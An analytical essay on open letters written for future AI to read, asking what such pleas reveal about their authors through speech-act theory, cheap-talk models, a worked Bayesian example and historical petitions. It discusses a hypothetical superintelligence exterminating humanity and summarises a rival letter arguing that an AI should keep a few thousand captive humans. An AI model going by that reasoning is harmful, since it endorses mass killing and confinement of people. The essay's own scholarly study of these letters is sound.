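# What letters to future AI show about the people who write them

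## Letters written for future AI to read

Letters to future AI are texts that people publish in the hope that an AI will read them, usually one far more capable than any that exists when they write. Most are pleas, in which a writer with no power over the AI asks it to do or refrain from something the writer cares about. The request is nearly always not to kill people. Academics, bloggers and anonymous forum users have been writing these letters since at least 2007, many for LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI.

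The writers tend to picture a reader that has no feelings about humans either way and could use their atoms for something else. So they seldom appeal to its kindness, and fill the letters with instrumental arguments, meaning reasons why sparing humans would serve the AI's own goals, whatever those are. For example, they argue that an AI that kills everyone may regret it later and need a lot of resources to bring people back, that the AI may be inside a test, or that it may one day meet aliens who disapprove of what it did.

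### How a letter could reach a model

Today's chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text, called the training data, to predict which words come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, and every document in the data changes them slightly. A letter in the training data therefore changes the model, though perhaps by too little to measure, and any effect that remains is present in every later conversation.

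A trained model also reads text while it works, such as a user's question, a file, or a web page it found through a search. Such text, which engineers describe as "in context", can change what the model does next but doesn't change its weights. Jeremy, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether people should jointly collect arguments for preserving humanity. Jeremy thought an AI weighing the question might find them in its training data "or via search".

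A letter in the training data competes with everything else on the web, and developers then train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, which can swamp whatever it learned earlier. If the letter is in the model's context, the model can read all of it, but somebody or something has to put it there. *An open letter to the AI*, an undated LessWrong post, suggests saving a short plea on your desktop and phone, just in case, under a file name such as "AI_Empathy_Request_ReadMe.txt". Most of the better-known letter writers have aimed at the training data instead.

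### The letters since 2007

Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal was closer to a threat than a plea. According to Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), Nelson publicly promised that if people built a friendly AI, he would have it create a copy of the rogue AI that might have come instead, test the copy in a simulation, and switch it off if it destroyed humanity there. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure it was not the copy. J. Storrs Hall made a gentler appeal in the preface to his book *Beyond AI*, an open letter urging future AIs "not to ditch the clunky, preliminary, primitive consciences we have given you", because a conscience would help them cooperate with one another.

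*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017) is a letter of about forty pages. Alexey Turchin entered the first version for a prize in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The 2021 revision offers around forty arguments. Most are long shots in the style of Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance that killing humans would bring disaster on the AI should outweigh the tiny value of their atoms. Turchin estimated that the arguments would raise humanity's chances of survival by about one per cent.

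*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, 2023) makes many of the same arguments in fifteen short sections. James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College, wrote the letter for LessWrong with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller. It begins with the words "Please spare humanity."

Another LessWrong user soon replied with a letter also titled *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, but changed the subtitle to offer reasons not to preserve humanity. The writer takes the 2023 arguments one at a time and concludes that an AI should keep a few thousand people at most, captive in a space habitat. Turchin commented that he did not endorse the letter. He had instructed AIs in his own text to use only the latest version he had authorised, and another commenter compared him to Moses forbidding additions to the commandments.

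Three more letters appeared in April 2025. Chakrabarti (2025) rewrote the 2023 Appeal as *Epistle to the Successor*, keeping some of it word for word but extending the plea to the ecosystem that people depend on and hedging much more. In *An open letter to future AI*, Byrne (2025) wrote a greeting in pseudo-code, text laid out like a computer program, because he thought training runs were most likely to pick up that form. The plain English version below it is a rough translation by Grok 3, a language model. At Easter, the think tank CIRSD published a religious letter whose writer addressed AI systems as "my dear children" and begged them not to lose touch with humanity and divinity in a pursuit of perfection.

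An undated letter by oimo-satooka, in *Open Letter to Future Intelligence*, has a purpose that the older letters lack. The writer wants any later intelligence that pieces together its own origins from public text to find at least one "contrary signal" among the fear and the talk of control.

### Writing for AI, and whether one text can matter

Letters are a small part of the wider practice of writing for AI. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, Dan Kagan-Kans's October 2025 article in The American Scholar, describes this practice mainly through the economist Tyler Cowen and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Cowen had said in a Bloomberg column that he now thought of himself as writing for AI as well as about it. He wanted to have influence and to teach the models about things he cares about, and he pointed out that anyone who posts in public is writing for them anyway. He also advised being nice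 to the models, in case they favour people who praise them.

Gwern thinks that text written now may shape the models that later models learn from, until AI systems can teach themselves and human writing no longer matters much. "By writing, you are voting on the future of the shoggoth," he told an interviewer. The shoggoth, a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, is a nickname for inhuman AI.

The blogger Scott Alexander took up the article in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* and separated three aims that people have in mind:

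- helping AIs learn what the writer knows;
- presenting arguments for the writer's beliefs, in the hope that AIs will come to share them;
- helping AIs model the writer closely enough to recreate or simulate that person later.

Alexander thinks the first aim will be useful only for a while, because AIs will soon be able to review the evidence on a topic as well as he can. The idea of being recreated gives him the creeps. The letters mainly try to persuade, which is the aim he doubts most.

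If someone writes a good essay for atheism, Alexander expects the developers' later training to determine how a model talks about religion, whatever the essay contributed. Without that training, or if the AI overcomes its effects, the AI might take something like an average of all the text it has read, and one essay would barely matter against centuries of argument. If it instead thinks the question through for itself, a superintelligence will soon be far past anything the essay could teach it. Writing to persuade an AI is useful only somewhere between these last two cases, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would lead us to expect a real system to fall there.

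Four years earlier, Turchin wrote chiefly for what he calls a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. In his view, this is the most dangerous kind of AI, because it understands little and faces pressure from competitors, and it may make choices that nobody can reverse. His idea also offers an answer to an objection that Jeremy received on the forum, that an AI unable to think of the arguments itself is probably too weak to destroy humanity. A Young AI might be strong enough to destroy humanity but still too ignorant to think of the arguments. I don't think that is absurd, but it requires this stage of development to last long enough for a letter to matter, and it doesn't address Alexander's point about the developers' later training.

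Nobody knows whether a text will gain or lose influence as models improve. Each new generation might amplify a well-put idea from the last, or it might rely less and less on what people wrote. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, expects some human influence to survive in the second case, but he told The American Scholar that it "feels like an overall rather uninspiring amount of influence". Kagan-Kans resorts to a comparison with elections, in which people vote without expecting to change the result.

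The letters also do a poor job of following the practical advice of Gwern, who did most to popularise the practice. His *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* recommends plain text on an open page that a crawler can download without logging in, and most of the letters meet this standard. But he warns against long quotations, because developers filter out duplicate text and may discard the whole document. Chakrabarti's reuse of the 2023 Appeal runs that risk. Gwern also advises against self-fulfilling prophecies, which work only on a reader who believes them, and he thinks models have become hard to fool this way. Turchin begins with one when he tells the AI that his text makes a benevolent AI more likely.

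Gwern encourages people to write down their values and preferences, especially those that would surprise someone. A wish not to be exterminated is about the least surprising preference a person can have. If the letters contain anything more surprising, it is in what else the writers ask for, what they would settle for, and what they expect to go wrong.

Alexander has a similar thought when he imagines a future AI that polls humans, living and dead, on the moral questions it cannot settle. He wonders why anyone would need a whole writing career to answer such a poll when a short list of moral opinions would do. A plea to a future AI resembles such a list. Even if no AI ever heeds it, it can inform a human reader, as long as the reader can tell what the writer wishes from what the writer claims.

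### One passage taken apart

The 2023 Appeal has a three-sentence section headed "If You Are Not Sentient". In it, Miller and his co-authors ask an AI that cannot feel, and so has no good or bad experiences, to consider that its preferences may deserve much less weight than human ones. They add that humans, if they survive, will probably go on to create sentient superintelligences, and they conclude, "You should wait at least until then before exterminating us."

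The authors ask the AI to wait. A request can't be true or false, but the rest of the letter and the authors' behavior elsewhere are evidence of whether they want what they ask for. The delay looks like a minimum, meant for a reader who might refuse anything larger. Taken literally, the request suggests that extermination would be acceptable once sentient machines exist, but the authors write in the next section that humans strongly value their survival.

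The request implies a fear that the authors do not state in these sentences. People do not ask to postpone something they think is impossible, so the authors must take seriously the prospect of an AI that feels nothing, gains the power to kill everyone and is inclined to use it. A footnote to a short story by Alexander, about a universe in which humans are the only conscious intelligent beings, hints that they also worry that nobody would be left to experience anything. Even if the four authors have these fears, that is little evidence that the danger is real.

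The passage's factual prediction is that if humans survive, they will probably build sentient superintelligences. Testing this requires evidence about whether machines can feel, whether people could build such machines, and whether they would choose to. The passage contains no such evidence, only the word "likely". The writers could deeply want to live and still be wrong about machine sentience.

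No experiment will settle the moral claim that preferences count for much less when no feeling lies behind them. Philosophers test such a claim by asking what else it implies and whether it gives believable answers in other cases. One awkward implication is that if sentience gives preferences their weight, the preferences of the sentient superintelligences in the prediction count too, so the principle gives human preferences priority only over those of an unfeeling AI.

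These parts can fail separately. If no computer can ever feel, the prediction is wrong and the reason for waiting until sentient machines arrive no longer holds, but the authors still want to live. If sentience turns out to be irrelevant to moral weight, the prediction may still come true.

The rival *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* responds to this passage by proposing that the AI keep a small captive population and compel it to perform any functions that require sentience. But Miller and his co-authors had argued that sentience affects whose preferences count, not that it is useful to an AI, so a supply of captive humans doesn't answer their argument.

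Chakrabarti's revision of the passage leaves the prediction almost unchanged, replacing "sentient" with "conscious", but weakens the moral claim. The passage now says only that certain theories of value give less weight to the preferences of beings without consciousness. Anyone can check this by reading the theories, and an AI could accept it without agreeing with them. The revision asks the AI to wait only if it thinks conscious machines would be valuable. It also asks the AI to tell humans, before they create conscious machines, about any reasons it finds why doing so would be a grave mistake. A footnote casts doubt on the prediction, citing the neuroscientist Anil Seth for reasons why computers of the present kind might never be conscious, however intelligent they become.

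## Why a plea written to persuade is still evidence of what its author wants

Nearly everyone who writes to a future AI is trying to change what it does, which is a good reason to doubt their arguments. Someone who badly wants an AI to think that killing humans would be a mistake will argue that it is one, whether or not this is true. But the plea is still evidence of what the writer wants, just as a car dealer's pitch is excellent evidence that the dealer wants to sell the car, even if it proves little about the car itself.

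### What a person does by asking

In his 1969 book *Speech Acts*, the philosopher John Searle analysed things that people do by speaking, such as stating, promising and requesting. He listed the conditions that each act has to meet if nothing is to be wrong with it. For a request they are roughly these:

- The speaker wants the hearer to do the thing (the sincerity condition).
- The hearer is able to do it, the speaker believes so, and it is not obvious to both of them that the hearer would do it anyway (the preparatory conditions).
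- The words count as an attempt to get the hearer to do it (the essential condition).

A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* groups speech acts by the state of mind they express. It classes pleading, begging and entreaty with requests, which express desire, and arguments with statements, which express belief. Most letters to future AI contain both kinds. "Please spare humanity" expresses a desire, while the suggestion that the AI may be inside a test expresses a belief.

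The essential condition explains why a wish to persuade is a reason to doubt a writer's arguments but not the plea. A request is by definition an attempt to get somebody to do something, so a writer who adds reasons is only making that attempt more thoroughly. A statement doesn't have to be an attempt to affect anyone, since you can state the time without caring whether anybody believes you. A writer who gains if the reader believes a statement has a motive to make it whether or not it is true.

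Searle borrows an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, so that they leave with identical lists. If the detective later realises that the man bought pork chops and not bacon, he can correct his own list. The shopper can't fix the same mistake by crossing out "bacon" on his. An instrumental argument is like the detective's list, and its author should withdraw it if it proves false. A plea such as "please spare humanity" is like the shopper's list, and would not be an error even if an AI read it and killed everyone.

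The preparatory conditions point to what the author fears, because it makes sense to ask an AI to spare humanity only if you think that it could do otherwise and might. That belief can be wrong. A host who asks a guest to open a window that is painted shut has still made a request, and the guest learns that the host thought the window would open. You can also ask for something that you think will very probably happen anyway, as people do when they remind a friend to lock the door. The author who advises saving a plea on your desktop just in case need not expect an AI ever to open it. A bare plea therefore shows which danger its author has in mind, but not how likely the author thinks it is.

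### From expressing a want to having one

Searle is explicit that a speaker who makes a request expresses a want even if he doesn't have it. A liar can plead. To get from the words to the author's state of mind takes a further argument:

1. A plea expresses a want that the reader do what it asks.
2. If the plea works, the author gets what it asks for.
3. People who don't want that thing therefore have less reason to write the plea than people who do, unless writing it pays them in some other way.
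4. So people who want the thing are more likely to write the plea, which makes the plea evidence of the want.
5. The wish to persuade comes from the same want, so discovering it gives no reason to doubt that the author has the want.

A plea written to persuade is still evidence of what its author wants, mainly because a successful plea delivers what it asks for. The author can benefit even if the argument is false. If an AI spares humanity because of a bad argument about simulations, the person who made up the argument still gets what they wanted. But someone who secretly hoped for human extinction would defeat their own purpose by persuading an AI to prevent it.

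Economists have studied the same difference in job applicants. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm with a demanding job and an easy one. An applicant called Sally would be bored in the easy job if she is able and miserable in the demanding one if she isn't. She will tell the firm the truth about her ability, because a wrong placement would hurt her too. Farrell and Rabin call her "self-signaling", meaning that she wants the firm to believe something about her if and only if it is true. If the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless, the firm learns nothing from what she says about her ability. Someone who pleads for survival is self-signaling about the wish to survive, but not about the claim that humans are useful to the AI, which that person wants the AI to believe whether or not it is true.

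A plea is evidence that its author wants something if people who want that thing are more likely to write the plea than people who don't. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more likely they are. Any ratio above 1 counts as evidence, so the evidence can be very strong (a ratio of 1,000) or very weak (1.01).

### A formula for motivated speakers

The psychologists Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, give a formula that can put a number on this ratio. They wanted to explain why people trust an eyewitness more than a defendant. In their model a speaker recommends an action to a listener, and the action is worth something to each of them. The speaker weighs the two rewards:

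joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The number λ (lambda) measures how much the speaker cares about the listener, from 0 (purely self-interested) to 1 (purely altruistic).

For each message that could be sent, the speaker works out how a naive listener, who takes words at face value, would act on hearing it. That gives every message an expected joint reward. The speaker then chooses among the messages with

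probability of a message ∝ exp(β × expected joint reward)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and exp is the exponential function. The number β (beta) says how reliably the speaker picks the best message. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the speaker almost always picks the message that pays best.

The real listener knows that the speaker chose the message in this way, and she uses Bayes' rule to infer which rewards would make such a message likely. Adjusting belief in a message for the speaker's intentions and incentives is called motivational vigilance. When Oktar and colleagues simulated the model with β set to 10, a listener who believed the speaker was purely self-interested learned nothing from hearing that an option was good for her.

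People's judgments follow a similar pattern. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), a fuller account of the model, 626 Americans judged recommendations such as a tip about a credit card. The tip came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who stood to earn a bonus of between $0 and $1,000. Participants believed the advice less as the bonus grew, but the drop was smaller when the adviser was someone close. Their average answers correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher in all three scenarios. So far, a much simpler rule that subtracts the adviser's incentive from the adviser's kindness has explained the answers about equally well.

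A second experiment, with 555 people, tested the formula against the crude rule. When adviser and listener gained together, for example by splitting the bonus, a larger bonus made people believe the advice more, a reversal that only the formula predicts. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have since measured language models against the same formula in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*

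The experimenters told participants what the adviser would earn and asked what they thought of the card. Someone reading a letter to a future AI to learn about people has the opposite task, because they don't know the author's reward. No experiment here tested that use of the formula, but the calculation is the same because Bayes' rule can update beliefs about either reward.

### One letter worked through

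Suppose an author can publish the message "sparing us serves you" or stay silent. A naive AI spares humanity with probability 0.6 if it reads the message and 0.4 if it doesn't. Sparing humanity is worth +1 or −1 to the author and +1 or −1 to the AI, with all four combinations equally likely. Not sparing it is worth 0 to both. Let β be 10.

The first case is a purely self-interested author, for whom λ = 0. If this author wants to survive, publishing has an expected reward of 0.6 and silence 0.4. Multiplying by 10 gives 6 and 4, and exp(6) is about 403 while exp(4) is about 55, so the author publishes with probability 403/(403 + 55), or 0.88. An author who would rather not survive has expected rewards of −0.6 and −0.4, and publishes with probability 0.12. An author who wants to survive is therefore 7.4 times as likely to publish the message as one who would rather not. The calculation doesn't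 depend on whether sparing humans is good for the AI, so the message is no evidence about that.

At λ = 0.5 the author weighs their own interests and the AI's equally. The author publishes with probability 0.88 if sparing humanity is good for both, 0.12 if it is bad for both, and 0.5 if their interests conflict. An author who wants to survive could be in the first or third situation, so their average probability of publishing is 0.69. For an author who doesn't want to survive, the average is 0.31. The ratio drops to about 2.2 to 1, and by the same arithmetic the message is now also evidence, by 2.2 to 1, that sparing humans serves the AI.

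| How much the author cares about the AI (λ) | Odds the message gives for "the author wants to survive" | Odds the message gives for "sparing humans serves the AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |

A message is better evidence of what its author wants when the author is more self-interested. An altruist might recommend sparing humanity purely for the AI's sake, so the recommendation is weaker evidence that the altruist wants humanity spared. In this model, self-interest means only indifference to the AI. The author's reward includes whatever the author values, so a writer who would die to save the whales can still have a λ of 0, meaning that the writer gives no weight to the AI's interests.

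Most of the letter writers are probably near the top of the table. They are writing to something they think may kill them, and they have little reason to care whether it achieves its goals. Some do profess affection, like the religious writer who calls AI systems "my dear children". Such a writer may mean it, but professing goodwill also makes advice more persuasive, so the affection deserves some of the same suspicion as the advice. A reader who thinks λ is as likely to be 0 as 0.5 ends up in between, at about 3.7 to 1 for the author's wish and 1.5 to 1 for the AI's interest.

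### What the numbers depend on

The figure of 7.4 makes little difference here because readers already know that most people want to live. If you were 95 per cent sure that an author did, the message would make you just over 99 per cent sure. The method is more useful for requests you would not have predicted.

The author also has to think that the letter might work. In the example, it raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, which is more than any letter writer would claim. Turchin's own estimate for his forty pages was about one per cent. If the effect is one percentage point and everything else stays the same, the ratio falls from 7.4 to 1.1. It returns to 7.4 if the author values survival at 20 instead of 1, which doesn't seem excessive for the survival of the species. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the formula supports only the weaker conclusion that a plea is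 evidence that its author wants what it asks for, provided the author thinks the plea might help and isn't acting only for the reader's sake.

Almost nobody has written to a future AI, either because the idea never occurred to them or because it seemed pointless. The two-option example is therefore badly wrong to treat silence as a sign that someone probably doesn't want to survive. A realistic model would have to include all the people who never considered writing. This makes a letter less likely from everyone, whether or not they want to survive, and the comparison between the two groups still holds only if both were about equally likely to think of writing.

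The example also assumes that what is good for the author is independent of what is good for the AI. If the AI knew that the two always went together, as they did for the people who split a bonus, a selfish author's plea would also be evidence about what is good for the AI. Many letter writers try to establish this link by arguing that an AI would be better off with humans around. But the participants in the experiment learned about the split from the experimenters. An AI that learns of the common interest only from the author has to discount it like the author's other claims, unless it can check the argument.

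### What cheap talk can hide

Economists use the phrase "cheap talk" for messages that senders lose nothing by sending and that don't bind them to anything. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, a 2025 paper on conflict between two sides, proves that cheap talk can't carry information if every type of sender wants more cooperation from the receiver, which seems to be a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from pleas. In the only stable outcome, which the paper calls "babbling", the receiver ignores the messages, so it makes no difference what the senders say.

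The result also applies to letters. If every possible author wants to be spared, a plea to be spared doesn't help us tell one author from another. The worked case avoided this problem only because it included authors who did not want to survive. So a plea can be evidence that its author wants something, but it is weak evidence of how much, since people who want it only mildly also gain by sounding desperate.

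The classic paper on the subject is less bleak. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when sender and receiver want somewhat different things, the sender will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer their preferences, the more the sender can reveal. For example, suppose an AI wants to give each human wish as much weight as its true strength warrants, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each author wants 0.1 more. In the standard textbook version of the model, all strengths are equally likely, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between what it wanted and what it got. An author can then credibly convey at most whether the wish is weaker or stronger than 0.3. If authors want at least 0.25 more, they can credibly convey nothing about its strength.

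Some information survives, Farrell and Rabin explain, because a rough vocabulary makes small exaggerations impossible. An author with a wish of strength 0.2 who claims to be in the upper range will get far more than he wanted, so he may prefer to tell the truth. This restraint is weaker in a letter about extinction, where it's hard to see what an author would lose if readers thought his wish was stronger than it is. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. The adjectives in a letter are therefore some evidence of how much its author cares, but much weaker evidence than anything that required a sacrifice from him.

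Writing a plea takes time that the author could spend on something else. Suppose, in the worked case with λ = 0, that this time is worth 0.2 to the author, exactly what an author who wants to survive expects to gain by publishing. Such an author publishes in half of cases. An author who doesn't want to survive would be giving up the time for a worse outcome, and publishes in less than 2 per cent of cases. The ratio of the two rates rises from 7.4 to about 28. On this reasoning, Turchin's forty pages are better evidence of a strong wish than a more emphatic one-line comment, unless he enjoyed writing them. Choices between two good things are also informative, because asking for one means giving up the other.

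The arguments in a letter have a further weakness as evidence about its author, because a competent persuader picks reasons that will move the reader. A writer who tells an AI that humans will be useful for dealing with aliens thinks the AI cares about such things, but may not care about aliens or think that usefulness is what makes human life worth preserving. Arguments that suit the reader badly are better evidence. A warning against losing touch with divinity is an odd thing to send to an indifferent optimiser, so divinity most likely matters to the person who sent it.

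### Pardon letters and pauper letters

Historians have long worked with texts that people wrote to those who had power over them. In *Fiction in the Archives* (1987), Natalie Zemon Davis studied letters of remission from sixteenth-century France, in which people who had broken the law, usually by killing someone, begged the king for a pardon. Fraher (1988), reviewing the book in *Criminal Defense as Narrative*, explains that by "fictional" Davis meant crafted rather than fraudulent. The supplicants gave shape and motive to something sudden and frightening, and in doing so told what History Today's *Make Believe* calls "the teller's truth".

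These people clearly wanted a pardon. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Fiction in the Archives*, it allowed them to escape both the unpredictable royal courts and the revenge of the victim's friends and family. A historian can infer the wish and both fears without believing their account of how the fight began.

The stories show what the king's officials were prepared to forgive. Men wrote that they had killed in "hot anger" after an insult to their honour, because the law could pardon an unpremeditated killing and the audience found such anger natural. A battered wife who killed her husband could not use this defence, since the audience assumed that he was entitled to beat her. Fraher notes that women who had killed their husbands relied more on suggestions of accident. This does not show that sixteenth-century wives were seldom angry, because they were writing for a reader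 who would not excuse their anger. Letter writers today, who expect an unsympathetic reader, similarly leave out how much they love their children.

A royal notary wrote out each pardon letter, fitting legal formulas around the supplicant's account, removing blasphemies and translating dialect into French. Davis thinks the stories remained largely the supplicants' own. Fraher, a lawyer by training, suspects that advisers did more than Davis allows, because every story had to fit a legal category of pardonable killing. He cites Thomas Green's work on medieval England, where juries regularly invented the details needed for a finding of self-defence. Fraher and Davis disagree about who came up with the story, but the person facing execution wanted the pardon whether or not an adviser suggested the hot anger.

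English pauper letters come from lower down the social scale and raise the question of authorship more sharply. In the early nineteenth century, poor people who had moved away from their home parish often wrote back to ask its officials, called overseers, for money. Sokoll's *Writing for relief* examines about 750 such letters from Essex. One writer, Benjamin Brooker, had been out of work for eleven weeks and told the overseer, "you must send me sum muney". He said that if the parish refused, he would come home and live at its expense. A note on the back of the letter records that the parish sent him ten shillings.

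Sokoll thinks that Brooker also wanted something else. Brooker's remarks about his "Busens" are oddly evasive, and in a letter some months later he asked for help in gaining a legal settlement, the right to poor relief, in the town where he now lived. A sincere request can still be a step towards a larger aim that the writer does not disclose. The premises above show only that the author wants the thing requested, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Someone who asks an AI to preserve humanity might want people to live, or might want enough civilisation left to finish building a better AI.

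In 1824 Ann Marsh, a widow with seven children, sent the parish of Chelmsford a formal petition in elegant copperplate, with touches of legal language. Sokoll concludes that she didn't write it. Charles Loosey probably did, a neighbour whose name heads a list of respectable inhabitants vouching for its truth. Phrases such as "numerous infant charge" reflect Loosey's education and what people expected of a petition. But the wish was still Marsh's, since she had already sent the parish a request three months earlier, in different handwriting. The parish did not grant that request, but after the petition she drew a weekly allowance until 1830.

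In other cases it is less clear whose wish the letter expresses. Ann Thudgett's letter asks for her full allowance in her own voice, then switches to the voice of the niece who looked after her. The aunt may have dictated the opening, but Sokoll finds it just as plausible that the niece composed the whole letter. Somebody wanted the money, but we can't tell from the letter alone whether it was the aunt, the niece or both.

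Historians differ on how to describe this mixture of need and technique. In *The English Pauper Letter, 1790-1830s*, King stresses that paupers wrote skillfully, alone or together, often with sophisticated rhetoric, and that they made claims as well as begging. Sokoll grants the rhetoric but judges the letters "highly credible" as accounts of how poor people lived. Both views can be right, since a person can describe real hunger with great skill.

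Sokoll trusts the factual content of the paupers' letters because the overseers could check it. They wrote to their colleagues in the parish where the pauper was living, they heard from the coachmen who delivered the money, and in 1831 one of them travelled to Yorkshire to inspect his parish's paupers there. French supplicants likewise had to defend their stories before a criminal court, where the victim's family could contradict them. Nobody can yet check what a superintelligence would gain from keeping humans alive, so there isn't the same reason to believe the factual claims of people who write to future AI. Evidence of their wishes depends less on such checks, because Ann Marsh's wish for money would have been just as plain if no overseer had ever looked into her case.

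### Letters whose authors may not mean them

The argument does not apply to people who gain from writing a plea whether or not it works. A prize can provide such a gain, and Turchin entered the first version of his letter for one. Suppose that in the worked case the author can expect a prize worth 0.2 just for publishing. With λ still at 0, an author who wants to survive now publishes with probability 0.98, and one who doesn't publishes with probability 0.5. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 7.4 to about 2. A large enough prize would take it close to 1, and the letter would then be almost no evidence that its author wants to survive.

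The prize hardly explains why Turchin published a longer revision four years later. What people do once a prize is no longer on offer is better evidence of what they want than the entry itself. A prize also affects which wishes appear, because entrants have to please the judges as well as the AI. A hope that every entry shares may therefore come from the rules of the competition.

A parody fails in a different way. Imagine a letter that begs a superintelligence to spare humanity because somebody has to water its plants. The university summary *What is a Speech Act by John Searle* describes how Searle revised his analysis to allow for insincere promises, so that a speaker need only intend his words to make him responsible for intending to do what he promises. The same revision works for requests. An insincere pleader accepts responsibility for wanting what he asks for, so we can accuse him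 of deceit when we find out that he doesn't want it. The parodist isn't lying, because he never accepts that responsibility.

J. L. Austin, who founded the study of speech acts, called non-serious uses of language parasitic on normal ones. Searle adopted the distinction, and Jacques Derrida attacked it. The dissertation *Deconstruction and Speech Act Theory* sides with Derrida against Austin but argues that Searle's version can still separate the two kinds of use. In practice, it is hard to tell which kind one is reading. The rival Appeal concludes that an AI should keep a few thousand humans captive in space. A reader who saw only that conclusion could take it for a sincere proposal, an exercise in finding holes in the original, or black humour. Very few people want to live in a world like that, so the reader needs much more evidence than the request itself to believe that its author does.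 Mistaking a joke for a sincere plea matters less when the request is "please spare us", because the joker almost certainly wants to be spared too.

Many open letters are addressed to one reader but written for another. Edmund Burke published his *Letter to the Sheriffs of Bristol* for other readers as well as the sheriffs. If the author of a letter to a future AI is really writing for humans, and thinks no AI will ever act on it, the reasoning from the payoff of a successful plea no longer applies. In the worked case, the AI would be equally likely to spare humanity whether or not the author published, and the ratio would be exactly 1.

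Such a letter is still useful evidence, but it has to be read as an attempt to persuade people. Its author may want to alarm the public, impress a forum, or get readers to think about what is worth saving. An author who wants to cause alarm benefits if readers believe the danger is great, so readers should discount the fear in the letter more than they would in a private plea. The wish for humans to survive is stronger evidence, because it is the most likely reason for raising the alarm.

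Practical details help to show which reader the author had in mind. Byrne's pseudo-code and Turchin's instructions to AIs about which version to use do little to impress humans, but they make sense if the author hopes a machine will read the text. Many authors presumably want to reach both humans and machines, and their pleas still keep some of their value as evidence of what they want.

When a person has an AI draft the letter, the AI does what Charles Loosey did for Ann Marsh. Someone who asks for a plea, reads it and publishes it under their own name has adopted the request. But the details become much weaker evidence of what the author wants than the general request does, and the details were the part that a reader couldn't have guessed. Suppose that people who care about whales would mention them in half of the letters they wrote by hand, and that people who don't care would do so in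 one letter out of twenty. An author who cares is then ten times as likely to mention whales as one who doesn't. Now suppose that a language model puts whales into every draft, and that authors who care leave them in 95 per cent of the time, while authors who don't care leave them in 80 per cent of the time. An author who cares is now only about 1.2 times as likely to mention them. (All four figures are invented.) Readers could recover much of the lost evidence from the author's notes, prompts and deletions. Byrne published the pseudo-code alongside Grok 3's rough translation, so readers can see which ideas were in his version.

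Halflight's *To Whatever Comes After Me* (2026) is a letter to a successor, with no human author named, written in the voice of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. It contains no plea for survival. Its main requests are that the successor question whatever it has been told about its own consciousness and not dismiss an earlier model's concerns as naive.

In Searle's terms these requests express wants, but whether anyone has those wants depends on whether a language model can want things, and good writing can't establish that. The formula requires only that the author's choice of message depend on its aim, so that a different aim would have produced a different letter. The author doesn't have to be conscious. One test is to change the model's instructions. If, given the opposite instruction, the same model just as readily tells a successor to accept whatever its makers say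 about its consciousness, then the original letter is evidence of the instruction and almost no evidence of any settled aim of the model. If the model resists, or keeps making the same request under many different instructions, the letter reflects some stable tendency, though that tendency may have come from its developers' training.

In either case, someone set up the page, presumably prompted the model, and decided that the result was worth publishing. Those choices are evidence of what that person wanted, just as commissioning a petition would be. They are weak evidence that the person agrees with any particular sentence, since someone may publish a machine's letter because they agree with it or simply because they find it interesting that a machine wrote it.

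## What the letters show their authors want and fear

Beyond the wish to live, the letters show what their authors want mainly through what they would accept if the AI refused their main request, what they offer or admit, and details that would not help persuade their intended reader. Fallback requests are especially useful evidence because naming a second-best outcome makes it a little easier for the AI to refuse the best one. An author therefore has a reason to leave out a fallback unless it matters to them.

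A sentence in a letter can show what its author values or only how the author pictures the AI. When Turchin argues that human atoms are worth almost nothing to an AI, he shows that he imagines a reader who cares what atoms are worth. One way to tell which is to imagine the same person writing to someone else. In a letter to a human kidnapper, Turchin would presumably leave out the argument about atoms and keep the request not to kill him.

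A passage is strong evidence that its author has a particular wish if it would be hard to explain without that wish, and weak evidence if another explanation works about as well.

### Forty arguments and one plea

Turchin gives his "Emotional message to the future AI" its own section, a single sentence in which he asks the AI to be benevolent and not to kill us. Nearly everything else in the letter is argument or explanation. How little emotion he shows is only weak evidence that he is cold, because he thinks emotion can't move the AI he is writing to.

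Some of his arguments involve God, souls and UFOs. Several times he interrupts them to reassure human readers, for example by saying he sees less than a 1 per cent chance that aliens are already here. These remarks are strong evidence of what he believes, because an AI would read them too and they can only make his arguments less convincing. They are weaker evidence that he worries about looking like a crank, since he may just be careful about stating his beliefs.

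He also fears that a Young AI might take other people's writing literally. His examples from discussions of AI safety include the ideas that the first AI must take over the world and that human consciousness is an illusion. He asks writers to be more careful because AI systems will read their work. His fear is probably real, since he addresses this request to humans and his wish to persuade an AI doesn't explain it.

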